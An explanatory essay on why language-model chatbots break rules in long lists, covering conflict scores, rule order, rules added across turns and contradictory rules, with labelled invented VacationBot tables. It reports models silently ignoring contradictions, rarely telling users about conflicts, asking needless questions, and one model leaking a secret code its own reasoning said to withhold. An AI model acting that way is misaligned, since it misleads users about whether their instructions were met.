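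They then made lists of eight, six, four and two rules by deleting rules at random. The short lists contain the same mix of rules as the long ones, so harder rules can't explain a lower average in the long lists. The per-rule rate of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.88 with two rules to 0.66 with ten, a loss of about 3.5% of the previous rate for each added rule. A rule's position in the list had no consistent effect.

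With the contradictions gone, this looks like overload, though many of the remaining rules could still be in soft conflict. Elder and colleagues suspected that they were, and devised a score to test this.

### What the conflict score measures

For every pair of rules in a list, they gave the model the same query with only those two rules and generated several replies. They define *c*ᵢⱼ as the number of replies that broke rule *i*, rule *j* or both. The conflict score of a list of *n* rules is then

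*c*ₛ = (sum of *c*ᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs) / *n*

The paper defines *c*ᵢⱼ as a number of replies, but the published scores make sense only if it is a share of replies. Llama broke 12% of rules in lists of two, so between 12% and 24% of its replies broke at least one rule, depending on how often it broke both in the same reply. The average score for two rules, 0.24, is within that range. If *c*ᵢⱼ were a count over five replies, the average would be at least 0.6.

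The average score is 0.24 with two rules, 0.67 with four, 1.17 with six, 1.59 with eight and 2.03 with ten. Elder and colleagues infer that longer lists contain more inherent conflict, which accounts for part of the decline in adherence. However, the formula sums *n*(*n* − 1) terms but divides only by *n*, so the score equals the average for a single pair multiplied by *n* − 1. Dividing the published scores by *n* − 1 gives 0.24, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23, so the average pair is no worse in the longer lists. The score rises because there are more pairs per rule, and it would rise in the same way for unrelated rules.

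Even the 0.23 could arise without conflict. If a model follows each of two unrelated rules 88% of the time, it breaks at least one in 1 − 0.88² = 23% of replies. The rules may still hinder each other, since the 88% was measured on lists of two, where any hindrance would already have lowered it. But the score can't be used to tell whether two rules hinder each other or are each slightly difficult. The score for ten rules was 18% higher when the researchers left the contradictions in, so conflict does raise it, but most of its value comes from something else.

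The rising score isn't evidence for the inference, but the inference could still be right. A rule in a list of ten has nine other rules that might hinder it, compared with one in a list of two, and a small hindrance from each would add up.

Elder and colleagues also compared the scores with how many rules the model followed after an automatic rewriting step. The correlation was −0.79 with two rules and −0.37 with ten. With two rules, the score and the adherence rate come from the same query and the same pair of rules, so a strong correlation mainly shows that the results are repeatable. With ten, the score comes from 45 pairs, so the correlation shows that trouble in pairs predicts trouble in the whole list. But the score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in adherence between lists, and a list of difficult but unrelated rules would also have a high score and low adherence.

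The researchers suggest two reasons the correlation weakens. Some conflicts may involve three or more rules, which a test of pairs can't detect, and models may also struggle with the sheer number of rules. They left separating the two to future work. Part of the weakening may also be statistical, because the two-rule comparison nearly measures the same thing twice.

### Measuring each rule alone first

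A cleaner measure of conflict starts with how often the chatbot follows each rule when it is the only one. Call these rates *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of replies that follow both rules when both are in the prompt. If neither rule affects the other, *p*ᵢⱼ should be close to the product of the two rates. The interaction is the shortfall:

interaction = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ

A positive value means the rules hinder each other, a negative value means they help each other, and a value near zero means they do neither. The following invented numbers describe VacationBot's replies to people who ask for recommendations. Rule 1 (at least ten recommendations) is paired first with rule 6 (at most 20 words) and then with rule 5 (consider what the user said earlier).

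| Invented example | Rule 1 alone | Other rule alone | Product | Both followed | Interaction | Share breaking at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Rules 1 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The last column gives the IBM measure for each pair. By that measure, rules 1 and 5 appear to conflict fairly seriously, but the only problem is that rule 5 is vague, so separating the two rules would not help.

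Recording how often the chatbot follows each rule when both are present also shows which rule it tends to drop. Suppose that VacationBot gives ten recommendations in 20% of these replies and stays within 20 words in 75%. Compliance with rule 1 has then fallen by 70 percentage points and compliance with rule 6 by only five, so rule 1 is the one it tends to drop.

A common test can miss this kind of conflict. In the invented replies, 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, exactly the share that follow both rules, so the failures are statistically independent even though the rules hinder each other badly. Vasileva concludes from the weak correlation between failures that models follow rules less often because rules accumulate, not because particular pairs interfere. But such a correlation can't detect a loss that is already present in both rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with the limit on line length is an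 extreme case. Given the full list, it broke the limit so consistently that these failures could hardly correlate with anything.

At twelve rules, Vasileva's screening removed about 98% of the combinations she drew, so the rules she tested together were unusually easy to combine. Conflict probably plays a larger part in a user's own list than in her tests.

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines interference as a drop in the expected satisfaction of one rule when a reply satisfies another. If both figures come from the same replies, this definition can also miss rules that hinder each other. VacationBot stays within 20 words in 75% of all the invented replies and in 75% of those with ten recommendations, so the two rules would count as neutral. Positive correlations also need careful interpretation. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*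 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 for the model DeepSeek-R1 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language, and calls the two synergistic. But they may overlap in meaning, so that a reply which does one nearly always does the other.

Few published experiments test each rule alone, but *Did You Forget What I Asked?* allows a rough estimate of whether a word limit and an exact number of bullet points hinder each other. On three models, this pair did 15 to 22 percentage points worse than the average compatible pair, though much of that gap may arise because both rules are fairly hard. Multiplying the two rules' success rates across all the lists of rules tested predicts that o4-mini would satisfy both in 72% of replies, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 65% and Llama-3.3-70B in 93%. The actual figures were about 71%, 58% and 80%, and only Llama's shortfall is hard to put down to chance. Because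 the lists contained up to five rules, the success rates are probably lower than they would be for each rule alone, so the two rules may hinder each other more than this comparison suggests.

Other rules are hard to follow even in a short list. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on instructions about videos and compared lists of at most three rules with lists of at least six. Models ended with a required closing phrase 88% of the time when the list was short and 60% when it was long. They summarised the video as instructed only 22% of the time with short lists and 30% with long ones. The short and long lists concerned different videos, so the rise probably isn't real, but shortening a list won't make models follow a rule like this reliably.

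A user who wants to calculate the interaction between two of her own rules needs three sets of replies, one for each rule alone and one for both together. With thirty replies in each set, the 0.57 in the table would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is small enough to detect a serious conflict but not a mild one.

### Conflicts among three rules

Three rules can contradict each other even if every pair is compatible. Suppose a reply must have exactly 60 words, exactly ten sentences and exactly five words in each sentence. Ten sentences of six words satisfy the first two rules, twelve sentences of five words satisfy the first and third, and ten sentences of five words satisfy the last two. No reply satisfies all three, because ten sentences of five words contain only 50 words. Elder and colleagues cite limits on words, sentences and sentence length as an example of a conflict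 their score would miss. They screened their lists for impossible versions of this combination, so any hidden conflict in ScaledIF must come from a version that is difficult but possible, or from other rules.

The same can happen to VacationBot if its author adds a rule to state the country and price of each recommendation. Ten cities with one-word names fit into 20 words, and so do six cities with their countries and prices. Ten cities with countries and prices take at least 30 words, which is over the limit. The new rule works with each old rule separately, and the fault appears only when someone asks for recommendations with all three rules in force.

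Pair tests also can't show for certain what the chatbot will do in such a case. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used results from pairs of contradictory instructions to predict which one a model would follow when three or five of them clashed. In every model they tested, the predictions improved when they also accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the task, so the pair results alone were not enough. The chatbot may also give no warning of the conflict. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that no reply could satisfy, and models usually carried out a part that looked satisfiable instead of reporting the contradiction.

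Testing every group of three is impractical, since a list of 20 rules contains 1,140 of them. It is easier to start with a rule that fails and search for the cause. The user can split the other 19 rules in half and test the failing rule with each half. If it fails with only one half, she splits that half again, and four or five rounds are usually enough to find the rule responsible. If it works with both halves, the list may be too long, or two rules in different halves may together cause the failure.

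To tell these apart, she can keep the list the same length but replace half of the other rules with harmless ones, such as a rule against mentioning submarines. Replacing rules makes a better comparison than deleting them because harmless rules still add to the load. Laddha and colleagues use a similar design in one experiment, changing the number of conflicts but not the number of instructions. If the chatbot starts following the failing rule again whichever half she replaces, the cause is probably a combination of rules from both halves. If the rule keeps failing either way, the length of the list is the more likely cause.

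### Rules that compete with the task

A chatbot can also break a rule because the user's request is difficult. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, adding five arithmetic problems to a writing task with a single formatting rule cut compliance from 86–89% to 67–72% across the three models. Since there was only one rule, neither the number of rules nor a conflict between them can explain the drop.

Some of these failures occur because the prompt doesn't make clear whether a rule covers the whole reply or just one part of it. One prompt asked for a rap that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap correctly and wrote the summary below it, which counted as a failure because the reply did not end with "Peace!" Many readers would say the model had done what it was told. Of 187 failures that the author inspected by hand, 44 were of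 this kind, and in another 19 the model applied the rule to only one part of the reply. Users can avoid this problem by stating how much of the reply a rule covers.

When an experiment changed only the reminder at the end of the prompt, the share of replies that followed every rule rose by just 2 to 6 percentage points on average. Compliance had reached 90% to 100% in an earlier experiment that combined a reminder with a more prominent instruction, but those prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do.

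That later experiment varied the number of rules and the number of arithmetic problems separately. With one rule, adding three problems lowered how often o4-mini followed all its rules from 100% to 97%. With five rules, the rate fell from 55% to 33%, or from about 89% to 80% for each rule if failures are independent. Llama's rate fell from 95% to 75% with five rules, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%. Each figure comes from about 20 prompts, so small differences mean little, but a long list of rules does seem to make some models less able to cope with a hard question. A user who tests her rules only on easy questions may therefore overestimate how well they work.

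The rules can also harm the answer. When models had a single arithmetic problem to solve, a formatting rule lowered accuracy by 7 points for o4-mini, 3 for DeepSeek and 11 for Llama. According to the paper's abstract, o4-mini's accuracy fell much further, from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for one problem without the rule and the second is for three problems with it.

Better evidence comes from *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who built AGENTIF. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, derived rules from its answers about things like length and method, and asked each question again with five of these rules. A correct answer that met all five was clearly possible, because the model had already written one. Even so, on the second attempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly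 answered only 85% of the questions that required combining several facts, 97% of the mathematics questions and 93% of the programming tasks.

Not all of that loss is due to the rules. When the researchers reworded mathematics questions to make them as long as the versions with rules, six smaller models got between 93% and 98% right again. With the rules, the same models got between 87% and 91%, so the rules themselves account for about 3 to 8 percentage points of the loss. In another test, Qi and colleagues required between 1 and 16 keywords. Models included over 94% of them on average but solved only 84% of the problems, and most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords. Counting broken rules would not have revealed this drop. *SciMIF* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which was generally more accurate on scientific questions without added instructions.

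### Rewriting the reply afterwards

A chatbot that struggles to answer a question and follow the rules at the same time may do better in two steps. Elder and colleagues gave models their own first replies and asked them to correct any broken rules while changing as little as possible. In the most effective version, the model wrote five revisions and a judge model picked the one that seemed to follow the most rules. With ten rules, this raised the average rate at which Llama followed each rule from 0.66 to 0.70. With two rules, the largest gain was 7 percentage points, for Mixtral-8x22B. Revising a draft worked better than writing five fresh replies and choosing the best.

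The judge was right about whether a reply followed a rule only 73% of the time. When programs chose the best revision instead, Llama reached 0.75, so better judging would roughly double the gain, but a quarter of the rules would still be broken. In the ten-rule test, rewriting also caused seven of 538 replies to stop addressing the query. Vasileva found similar limits with newer models. Correcting a reply or choosing the best of five attempts let them handle only one or two more rules before most replies contained a failure, and asking them to plan before writing made no difference.

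Moving the formatting to a second step does more to improve the answer. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), requiring answers in JSON lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy on hard mathematics by 36 percentage points. Letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. *The Format Tax* (2026) also reports that a second turn recovers most of the lost performance, but the model generates roughly twice as much text.

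Someone using an ordinary chatbot can test for a conflict by asking it to revise its reply to follow the rule it broke without breaking the others. If the revision succeeds, the rules are compatible for that question, and the first attempt failed for some other reason, such as the length of the list or the difficulty of the task. If several revisions fix one rule only by breaking another, those two rules probably conflict.

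## Choosing where rules stand: order in the list and place in the conversation

If a rule works alone but fails in the full list, and no other rule seems to be blocking it, the easiest fix to try is moving it. A user can change its rank, meaning its place in the list. She can also change when it enters the conversation, by keeping it in a standing list or putting it in a message. Experiments on rank have produced conflicting results. Most experiments on timing have found that models follow a rule less often when the user gave it many turns ago.

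### Early words and late words

Lists of required words are the simplest way to study rank, because any word can go anywhere in the list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, asked five models to write a sentence containing between 3 and 20 given words, and shuffled the words many times. Every model included words from some places in the list more often than others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B included early words more often, while LLaMA2-7B included late ones more often. The paper also lists LLaMA3-8B as better with late words, but that model's plotted results fall from the first place to the last, so it is unclear which words it handles better.

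Jaroslawicz and colleagues looked for the same effect in IFScale, on lists of up to 500 words. They divided the share of words a model omitted from the last third of the list by the share it omitted from the first third, so a ratio of 2 means it omitted late words twice as often. According to Kutomanov, the ratio is close to 1 for short lists, peaks at 150 to 200 words and falls on the longest lists. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, since a model that omits half of the early words can't have a ratio above 2.

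The peak may also have moved, because the newer models in Arize's rerun included all 500 words, leaving no early or late errors to compare.

### Hard rules first

Users seldom write lists of required words, so tests with mixed rules are more relevant. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a small preliminary experiment that used 20 writing tasks with six rules each and tried all 720 possible orders of the rules. The order affected how well all three models followed the rules, but the best place for a rule depended on the model and, within a model, on whether the rule concerned a long or a short stretch of text.

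Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested a more specific idea, that models do better when the hardest rules come first. They attached seven rules to each of 200 tasks in ten different combinations and arranged each combination in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. They measured a rule's difficulty by how often models broke it. To describe an order, they looked at every pair of rules and counted whether the harder one came first:

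ordering score = (pairs with the harder rule first − pairs with the easier rule first) / all pairs

Seven rules make 21 pairs. The score is 1 when the list runs from hardest to easiest, −1 when it runs from easiest to hardest, and near 0 when the order is unrelated to difficulty.

Most of the six models did better as the score rose. LLaMA3-8B's per-rule rate went from 53.3% with the easiest rules first to 61.0% with the hardest first. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 5 points, and order made a clear difference for LLaMA3-70B only when the list grew to nine rules. Across three sets of orders with the same score, close to 0, LLaMA3-8B's rate stayed between 55.5% and 56.9%, so its gain of nearly 8 points is unlikely to be noise.

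Two kinds of rule accounted for roughly two thirds of that gain, although they made up only one seventh of the rules. LLaMA3-8B answered in the required language 28% of the time when the easy rules came first and 67% when the hard ones did. It followed a ban on commas 23% of the time with the easy rules first and 53% with the hard ones first. Rules about length were also hard, but moving them forward added less than 3 points.

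LLaMA3-8B followed the easiest kinds of rule less often when they moved towards the end of the list. Compliance with rules about added content, such as a postscript, fell from 81% to 75%. The model may simply follow early rules more often, whether they are hard or easy. That would explain much of the result but not all of it, because rules about capital letters also moved towards the end and compliance with them rose from 50% to 59%. Reordering the list also changes each rule's neighbours, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from the effect of position.

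Even the best order left a poor result. LLaMA3-8B followed all seven rules in 3.5% of replies, compared with 2% in the worst order.

### One rule moved through a long file

Two other experiments found no clear effect. Elder and colleagues wondered whether their longer lists did worse because they had more rules in the middle. Models often answer questions about a long text best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". With ten rules in random order, they found no consistent relationship between a rule's place and how often their models followed it, and rules in the middle did about as well as those at either end.

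McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested one rule in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rule required a short, fixed comment at the start of every function (a named block of code) that the agent wrote or changed. Without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment. McMillan put the rule at five positions in a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions for each. From the first position to the last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.83).

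The observed gap between the top and the bottom of the file was 5.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly 12. McMillan's conclusion that the data rule out effects larger than about 6 points is therefore too strong. In McMillan's simulations, a study of this size would detect a 10-point shift 99% of the time, which makes a gap near 12 points unlikely. Such a study could easily miss a gap of 3 or 4 points.

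McMillan also varied the length of the file. Compliance was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line one, with no reliable trend in between. Splitting the instructions across several files made no detectable difference, and neither did putting a contradictory instruction in a second file. The programming task mattered much more. The agent complied 71% of the time when it built a new page and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

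### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Rules in the list | Models | Effect of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 to 20 required words | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama models | Some do better with early words, others with late ones |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Up to 500 required words | 20 models from 2025 or earlier | More late omissions, especially at 150 to 200 words |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 mixed rules | Three small models | Best place varies with the model and the rule |
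| Zeng and colleagues | 7 or 9 mixed rules | Six models, mostly small | Hardest first is usually better, by 8 points for LLaMA3-8B |
| Elder and colleagues | 10 mixed rules | Five open models | No consistent effect |
| McMillan | 1 rule in a 250-line file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap of 6 points that could be chance |

Differences between models are the best-supported explanation. In separate studies, Li, Chen, Zeng and their colleagues each gave the same lists to several models and found that the pattern differed by model. This may also explain the IBM result from Elder and colleagues. If one model follows early rules more often and another follows late ones, rank matters for both, but there is no consistent pattern across models. Elder and colleagues give no rates for individual places in the list, so we can't tell whether this happened.

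Chen and Zeng both found that the kind of rule also matters when they compared different rules on the same model. McMillan tested a simple rule that applied to every function, so his result may not carry over to a rule like "consider what the user said earlier".

There is less evidence on list length. IFScale tested a wide range of lengths, but only with keywords. McMillan also compared rules in the middle and at the bottom of 100-line and 500-line files, and found no sign that position mattered more in the longer file. Nobody has tested this with long lists of mixed rules like the ones users write.

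Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in precision. Elder and colleagues had 538 replies for each place in the list. For a model that follows two thirds of its rules, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points between two places would be hard to distinguish from chance. Zeng and colleagues based each ordering score on 2,000 prompts containing seven rules each, so they could detect smaller effects. Like Chen and colleagues, they also switched off the random variation in the models' replies, which makes the effect of order easier to see. But ordinary chatbots' replies vary, and a user might never notice a difference of a few points.

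For someone with ten or twenty rules and a current model, moving the rule that fails most often to the top takes little effort and might help a little. The evidence doesn't justify spending an afternoon ordering the rest. The effect of moving the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message is no more predictable, as Eliav found.

### Rules that arrive during a conversation

In McMillan's data, whether Claude Code followed a rule depended more on how far the session had progressed than on the rule's position in the list. Claude Code reads its file at the start of a session, and with each further function it wrote, the odds that it would include the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. In two thirds of sessions it left the comment out at least once, typically for the first time in the fourth function. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the results, and it varied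 with the task (one showed no steady decline), so the finding needs to be replicated. But it suggests that a model can stop following a rule even if nobody has added to the list.

Kutomanov describes two tests from 2024 that studied the same thing in conversations by adding rules at different turns. In *MMMT-IF*, a model answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while the user added requirements about the form of the answers, such as the first letter of a sentence, with up to six in force at once. Averaged over three models, the share of requirements met fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. *Multi-IF* had three turns and added one requirement at the second and another at the third. All 14 models got worse with every turn, and o1-preview's score fell from 0.877 to 0.707.

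In both tests the number of rules grew along with the conversation, so the decline could have come simply from having too many rules to follow. In a further *MMMT-IF* experiment, repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points on average. The number of requirements was the same, so much of the difficulty must have come from having them scattered across the conversation.

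A reminder did much less in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, where the rules and the task were already in a single prompt. The two tests used different models and rules, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that collecting scattered rules would help more than repeating rules already in one place.

The models in the 2024 tests are now old. The more recent evidence comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026). They extracted 1,446 rules from real conversations, including "All responses must be snarky", and kept only rules that models wouldn't follow by default and that judge models usually agreed on. They then simulated 50-turn conversations with ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and counted a reply as correct only if it followed every rule in force.

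With one rule in the first message, average accuracy dropped by 26% from the first turn to the last. With three rules in the first message, it dropped by 38%. When the user gave one rule at the start and added two later, it dropped by 63%. This last figure exaggerates the effect of time, because the first reply had to follow only one rule and the last had to follow three.

The comparison is fairer once the user has given all three rules. When a new rule arrived every five turns, the third came at turn 11, and from then on accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with all three. The same happened from turn 21 when a new rule arrived every ten turns. So with the same number of rules in force, models did worse when the rules had arrived separately. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. Another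 possible explanation is that the model imitates its earlier replies, several of which it wrote under only one or two of the rules. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, but it followed the same trend. It lost 25% when given three rules from the start and 40% when given them separately, ending below 60% in both cases. It is a small, cheap model, so larger current models may decline less.

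The judge model's errors also make these scores too low. It wrongly rejects 11.5% of answers that follow a single rule, so a reply that follows three rules has only about a 69% chance of passing if the errors are independent. This lowers the scores for three rules at every turn, but a constant error rate wouldn't make accuracy fall as the conversation goes on.

### The last thing the user asked for

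The order of rules matters more when they arrive one at a time. Zeng and colleagues repeated their experiment as a conversation, giving the model the task first and then one rule per turn, and checked only the final reply. LLaMA3-8B followed 44.5% of the rules when the easiest came first and 70.7% when the hardest did, a gap more than three times as large as in a single prompt. Putting all the rules in one prompt produced a rate between those of the worst and best orders in the conversation.

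Part of the reason is that the model often failed to follow the rules it received first. It followed rules about added content 87% of the time when they came last but only 17% when they came first. In a single prompt, it had followed such rules slightly more often when they were near the start. It also followed rules about length more often when they came late in the conversation, at 63% compared with 44%.

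Rules about language were different, with 71% compliance when they came early and 64% when they came late. A model that revises its text to satisfy a new request will probably keep the language, but can easily drop a postscript or make the text longer. Leaving the word limit until the end is therefore safer when a user is shaping a single document over several messages.

### Said once or kept in a list

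A rule in a standing list differs from the same rule said in passing. The product puts the standing list in the prompt at every turn, usually in the same place, with all the rules together. A remark made at turn 4 also stays in the prompt at first, but it sits among questions and answers, and each new turn adds more text after it. In a long enough conversation, it may disappear. Canaverde and colleagues removed the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's limit, whereas ConstitutionMaker removed old turns but kept the principles.

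The meaning of a passing remark is also less certain. If someone planning a trip writes "shorter, please", she may want one short reply or a short reply every time. To move the remark to the list, she has to decide which she wants. The simulated users in SEQUOR always meant their rules to last, so the results are weak evidence about remarks whose duration is unclear.

Editing a rule in the list removes the old version from the list, but correcting it in conversation leaves both versions in the prompt. In SEQUOR, the models' accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time the user replaced a rule. It then often fell faster than it had after the first rule, perhaps because the old rule and the replies that followed it were still in the prompt.

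A standing list probably doesn't stop models from drifting away from the rules in long conversations, though. In SEQUOR's simplest test, the only rule came at the top of the conversation, much as a system prompt does, and models still followed it less often as the conversation grew. None of these experiments compared a rule in the system prompt with the same rule in the first message over 50 turns. A user whose chatbot starts to ignore its rules late in a chat can paste the list in again or start a new chat. Starting a new chat is also a quick way to find out whether the length of the conversation is the cause.

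### A shuffle test for one's own list

The effect of rank varies so much between models and rules that the only way to know whether it matters for a particular list is to test it. A chatbot's replies vary even when the order stays the same, so the test needs several runs of each order to show whether results differ more between orders than between runs of the same order.

For VacationBot, the author could prepare 20 short test conversations in which the user mentions a personal need, such as a vegetarian diet, before asking for advice. In ten of them, the user asks to see the options, so rule 1 (at least ten recommendations) should apply. In the other ten, the user asks for a decision, so rule 2 (one recommendation) should apply. Rules 3 and 4, about asking for the user's budget and interests, apply in ten conversations each. Rule 5 (consider what the user said earlier) and rule 6 (at most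 20 words) apply in all 20. Each run of 20 replies therefore requires 80 checks.

She then does five runs with the rules in their current order and five more, each with a different random order. The model and the test conversations stay the same. The numbers below are invented. The shuffled runs are listed by the position of rule 5, which was first, second, third, fourth and sixth.

| Invented example | Rule 5 followed, of 20 | Rule 6 followed, of 20 | All checks passed, of 80 |
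|---|---|---|---|
| Current order, five runs | 9, 11, 10, 8, 12 | 18, 17, 17, 19, 16 | 49, 51, 47, 50, 48 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Five random orders | 17, 16, 12, 9, 6 | 13, 12, 15, 16, 19 | 52, 51, 49, 47, 46 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The standard deviation measures how far the runs typically lie from their average. With five runs of each kind, she should take the difference seriously only if the standard deviation for the random orders is at least 2.5 times that for the repeated runs, since chance alone produces a ratio that large about one time in twenty. The ratio for all checks together is only 1.6, so order seems to make little difference overall. The ratio for rule 5 is 2.9, and the rule did much better near the top of the list.

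This doesn't show in the total because rule 6 moved in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 2.4. Mentioning the user's diet takes words, so a chatbot that follows rule 5 more often may go over the limit more often. Putting rule 5 first would then favor it over rule 6, and the author might prefer to raise the limit.

She should confirm the result before changing anything, because she picked the most striking of several scores and because shuffling moved every rule, not just rule 5. In a second test, she can move only rule 5 to the top, leave the others in their current order, and compare the two lists on fresh replies. Rules 1 and 2 need separate attention because they contradict each other, and a new order may only change which one the chatbot obeys.

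Ten runs of 20 conversations produce 200 replies, which is a lot to check by hand. A quicker test is to compare the current order with its reverse and score only the most important rule. This will miss small effects, but a user would hardly notice them. If neither order does better, she can arrange the list for convenience and put rules on the same subject together, so contradictions are easier to see.

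## What a chatbot does when two rules contradict each other

Reordering contradictory rules doesn't make them compatible. Suppose someone asks VacationBot to recommend a dog-friendly hotel in San Francisco. Rule 1 requires at least ten recommendations, rule 2 allows only one, and both apply. VacationBot can do one of five things.

| Behaviour | Reply to the hotel question | How it looks to the user |
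|---|---|---|
| Obeys one rule consistently | One hotel, every time | The chatbot seems to have forgotten the rule about ten |
| Alternates | One hotel today, ten tomorrow | The chatbot seems unreliable, or her latest edit seems to have worked |
| Blends the two | Five hotels, or ten with one marked as the best | Five looks like a mistake, but ten with a favourite may look like a good answer |
| Asks | A question about whether she wants one hotel or several | She learns about the conflict but has to wait for her hotel |
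| Chooses and says so | One hotel, and a sentence about the rule it set aside | She gets an answer and learns about the conflict |

In the study by Petridis and colleagues, VacationBot alternated between the two rules. Distinguishing alternation from consistently following one rule requires several replies to the same message, each in a new chat. Even five replies may not be enough, because a chatbot that picked a rule at random each time would follow the same rule all five times in one test out of 16.

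Blending is the hardest behaviour to judge. A list of five hotels breaks both rules. A list of ten hotels with one marked as the best also breaks rule 2 as written, but it probably gives the user what she wanted from each rule.

### Models find most contradictions when asked to look

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models can find a contradiction and whether they mention it. They wrote 100 short requests for things like emails, travel plans and reviews. GPT-4o expanded each one with requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, and then wrote new requirements that contradicted them. For example, one email had to have exactly five sentences, and a new requirement set a minimum of ten. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised any conflict open to dispute, such as a limit of 150 to 200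 words combined with a demand to be brief.

The researchers then added one contradictory requirement at a time to the end of a request, which gave 864 instructions with one conflict each. They showed 18 models these instructions and the 100 without a conflict, and asked whether each contained one. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model misses conflicts or reports ones that aren't there. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% and GPT-4o scored 84.9%, while random guessing would score about 49%. Several of the smallest open models did worse than guessing.

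An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. But the same 100 conflict-free instructions served as the comparison for every kind of conflict, so the published scores are enough to work out the counts:

| Model | Conflicts found, of 864 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 794 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 852 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 742 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed almost no conflicts, but it reported one in about a quarter of the instructions that had none. Some of these reported conflicts may be soft conflicts that the annotators had accepted.

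Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 47 of the 100 conflicts between a keyword and a phrase, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" and a required opening that contains it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all 100. Rules 1 and 2 both concern the number of recommendations, so a model should find that conflict fairly easily. But unlike the examples in ConInstruct, they conflict only when the user asks for a recommendation.

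### The same models rarely mention them

He and colleagues next gave six models instructions containing one to six conflicts and let them answer. GPT-4o classified the 3,600 replies, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of the 400 the researchers checked.

When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts most often, in 45% of its replies. It asked the user what to do in 36% of replies, and in the other 9% it chose for itself and said so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of replies when there were one or two, and in 64% when there were five or six.

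The study doesn't show which of the silent behaviours the user would get. It groups obeying one rule with blending the two, and it can't detect alternation because it has only one reply to each instruction.

Finding a conflict and mentioning it are different tasks. When asked whether an instruction contains a conflict, a model only needs to compare the requirements and answer yes or no. But a request to write an email doesn't ask the model to report on the instructions, and an email that meets most of the requirements looks complete. If training rewards completed tasks more than questions, it will make models even less likely to mention conflicts, though ConInstruct doesn't test this.

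*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) reports a similar gap in a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The system prompt required answers only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. With one unrelated exchange between the two instructions, the model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time. With eight exchanges in between, it never did. Yet when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the model was almost always right, however many exchanges separated them.

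A model may identify the problem while working on its answer and still not act on it. Kariyappa and Suh also read the reasoning that models write before they reply. In one case, the reasoning included a note that the reply must not contain a secret access code, but the reply contained the code.

Models can ask about conflicts far more often when told to, but they also ask when there is no conflict. Before each instruction, He et al. added a prompt telling the model to check for conflicts and ask the user about any it found. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked about 40% of the instructions with no conflict. Among the four models in this test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of needless questions, at 22%, and GPT-4o mini had the highest, at 53%.

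### Does the later rule win?

In most of these tests, the contradictory requirement came last. If a model then writes ten sentences instead of five, it may favour later requirements in general, or that particular requirement may be easier to meet. The order also gives the model a reason to follow the last requirement, which reads like a correction because it contradicts an otherwise complete set of instructions.

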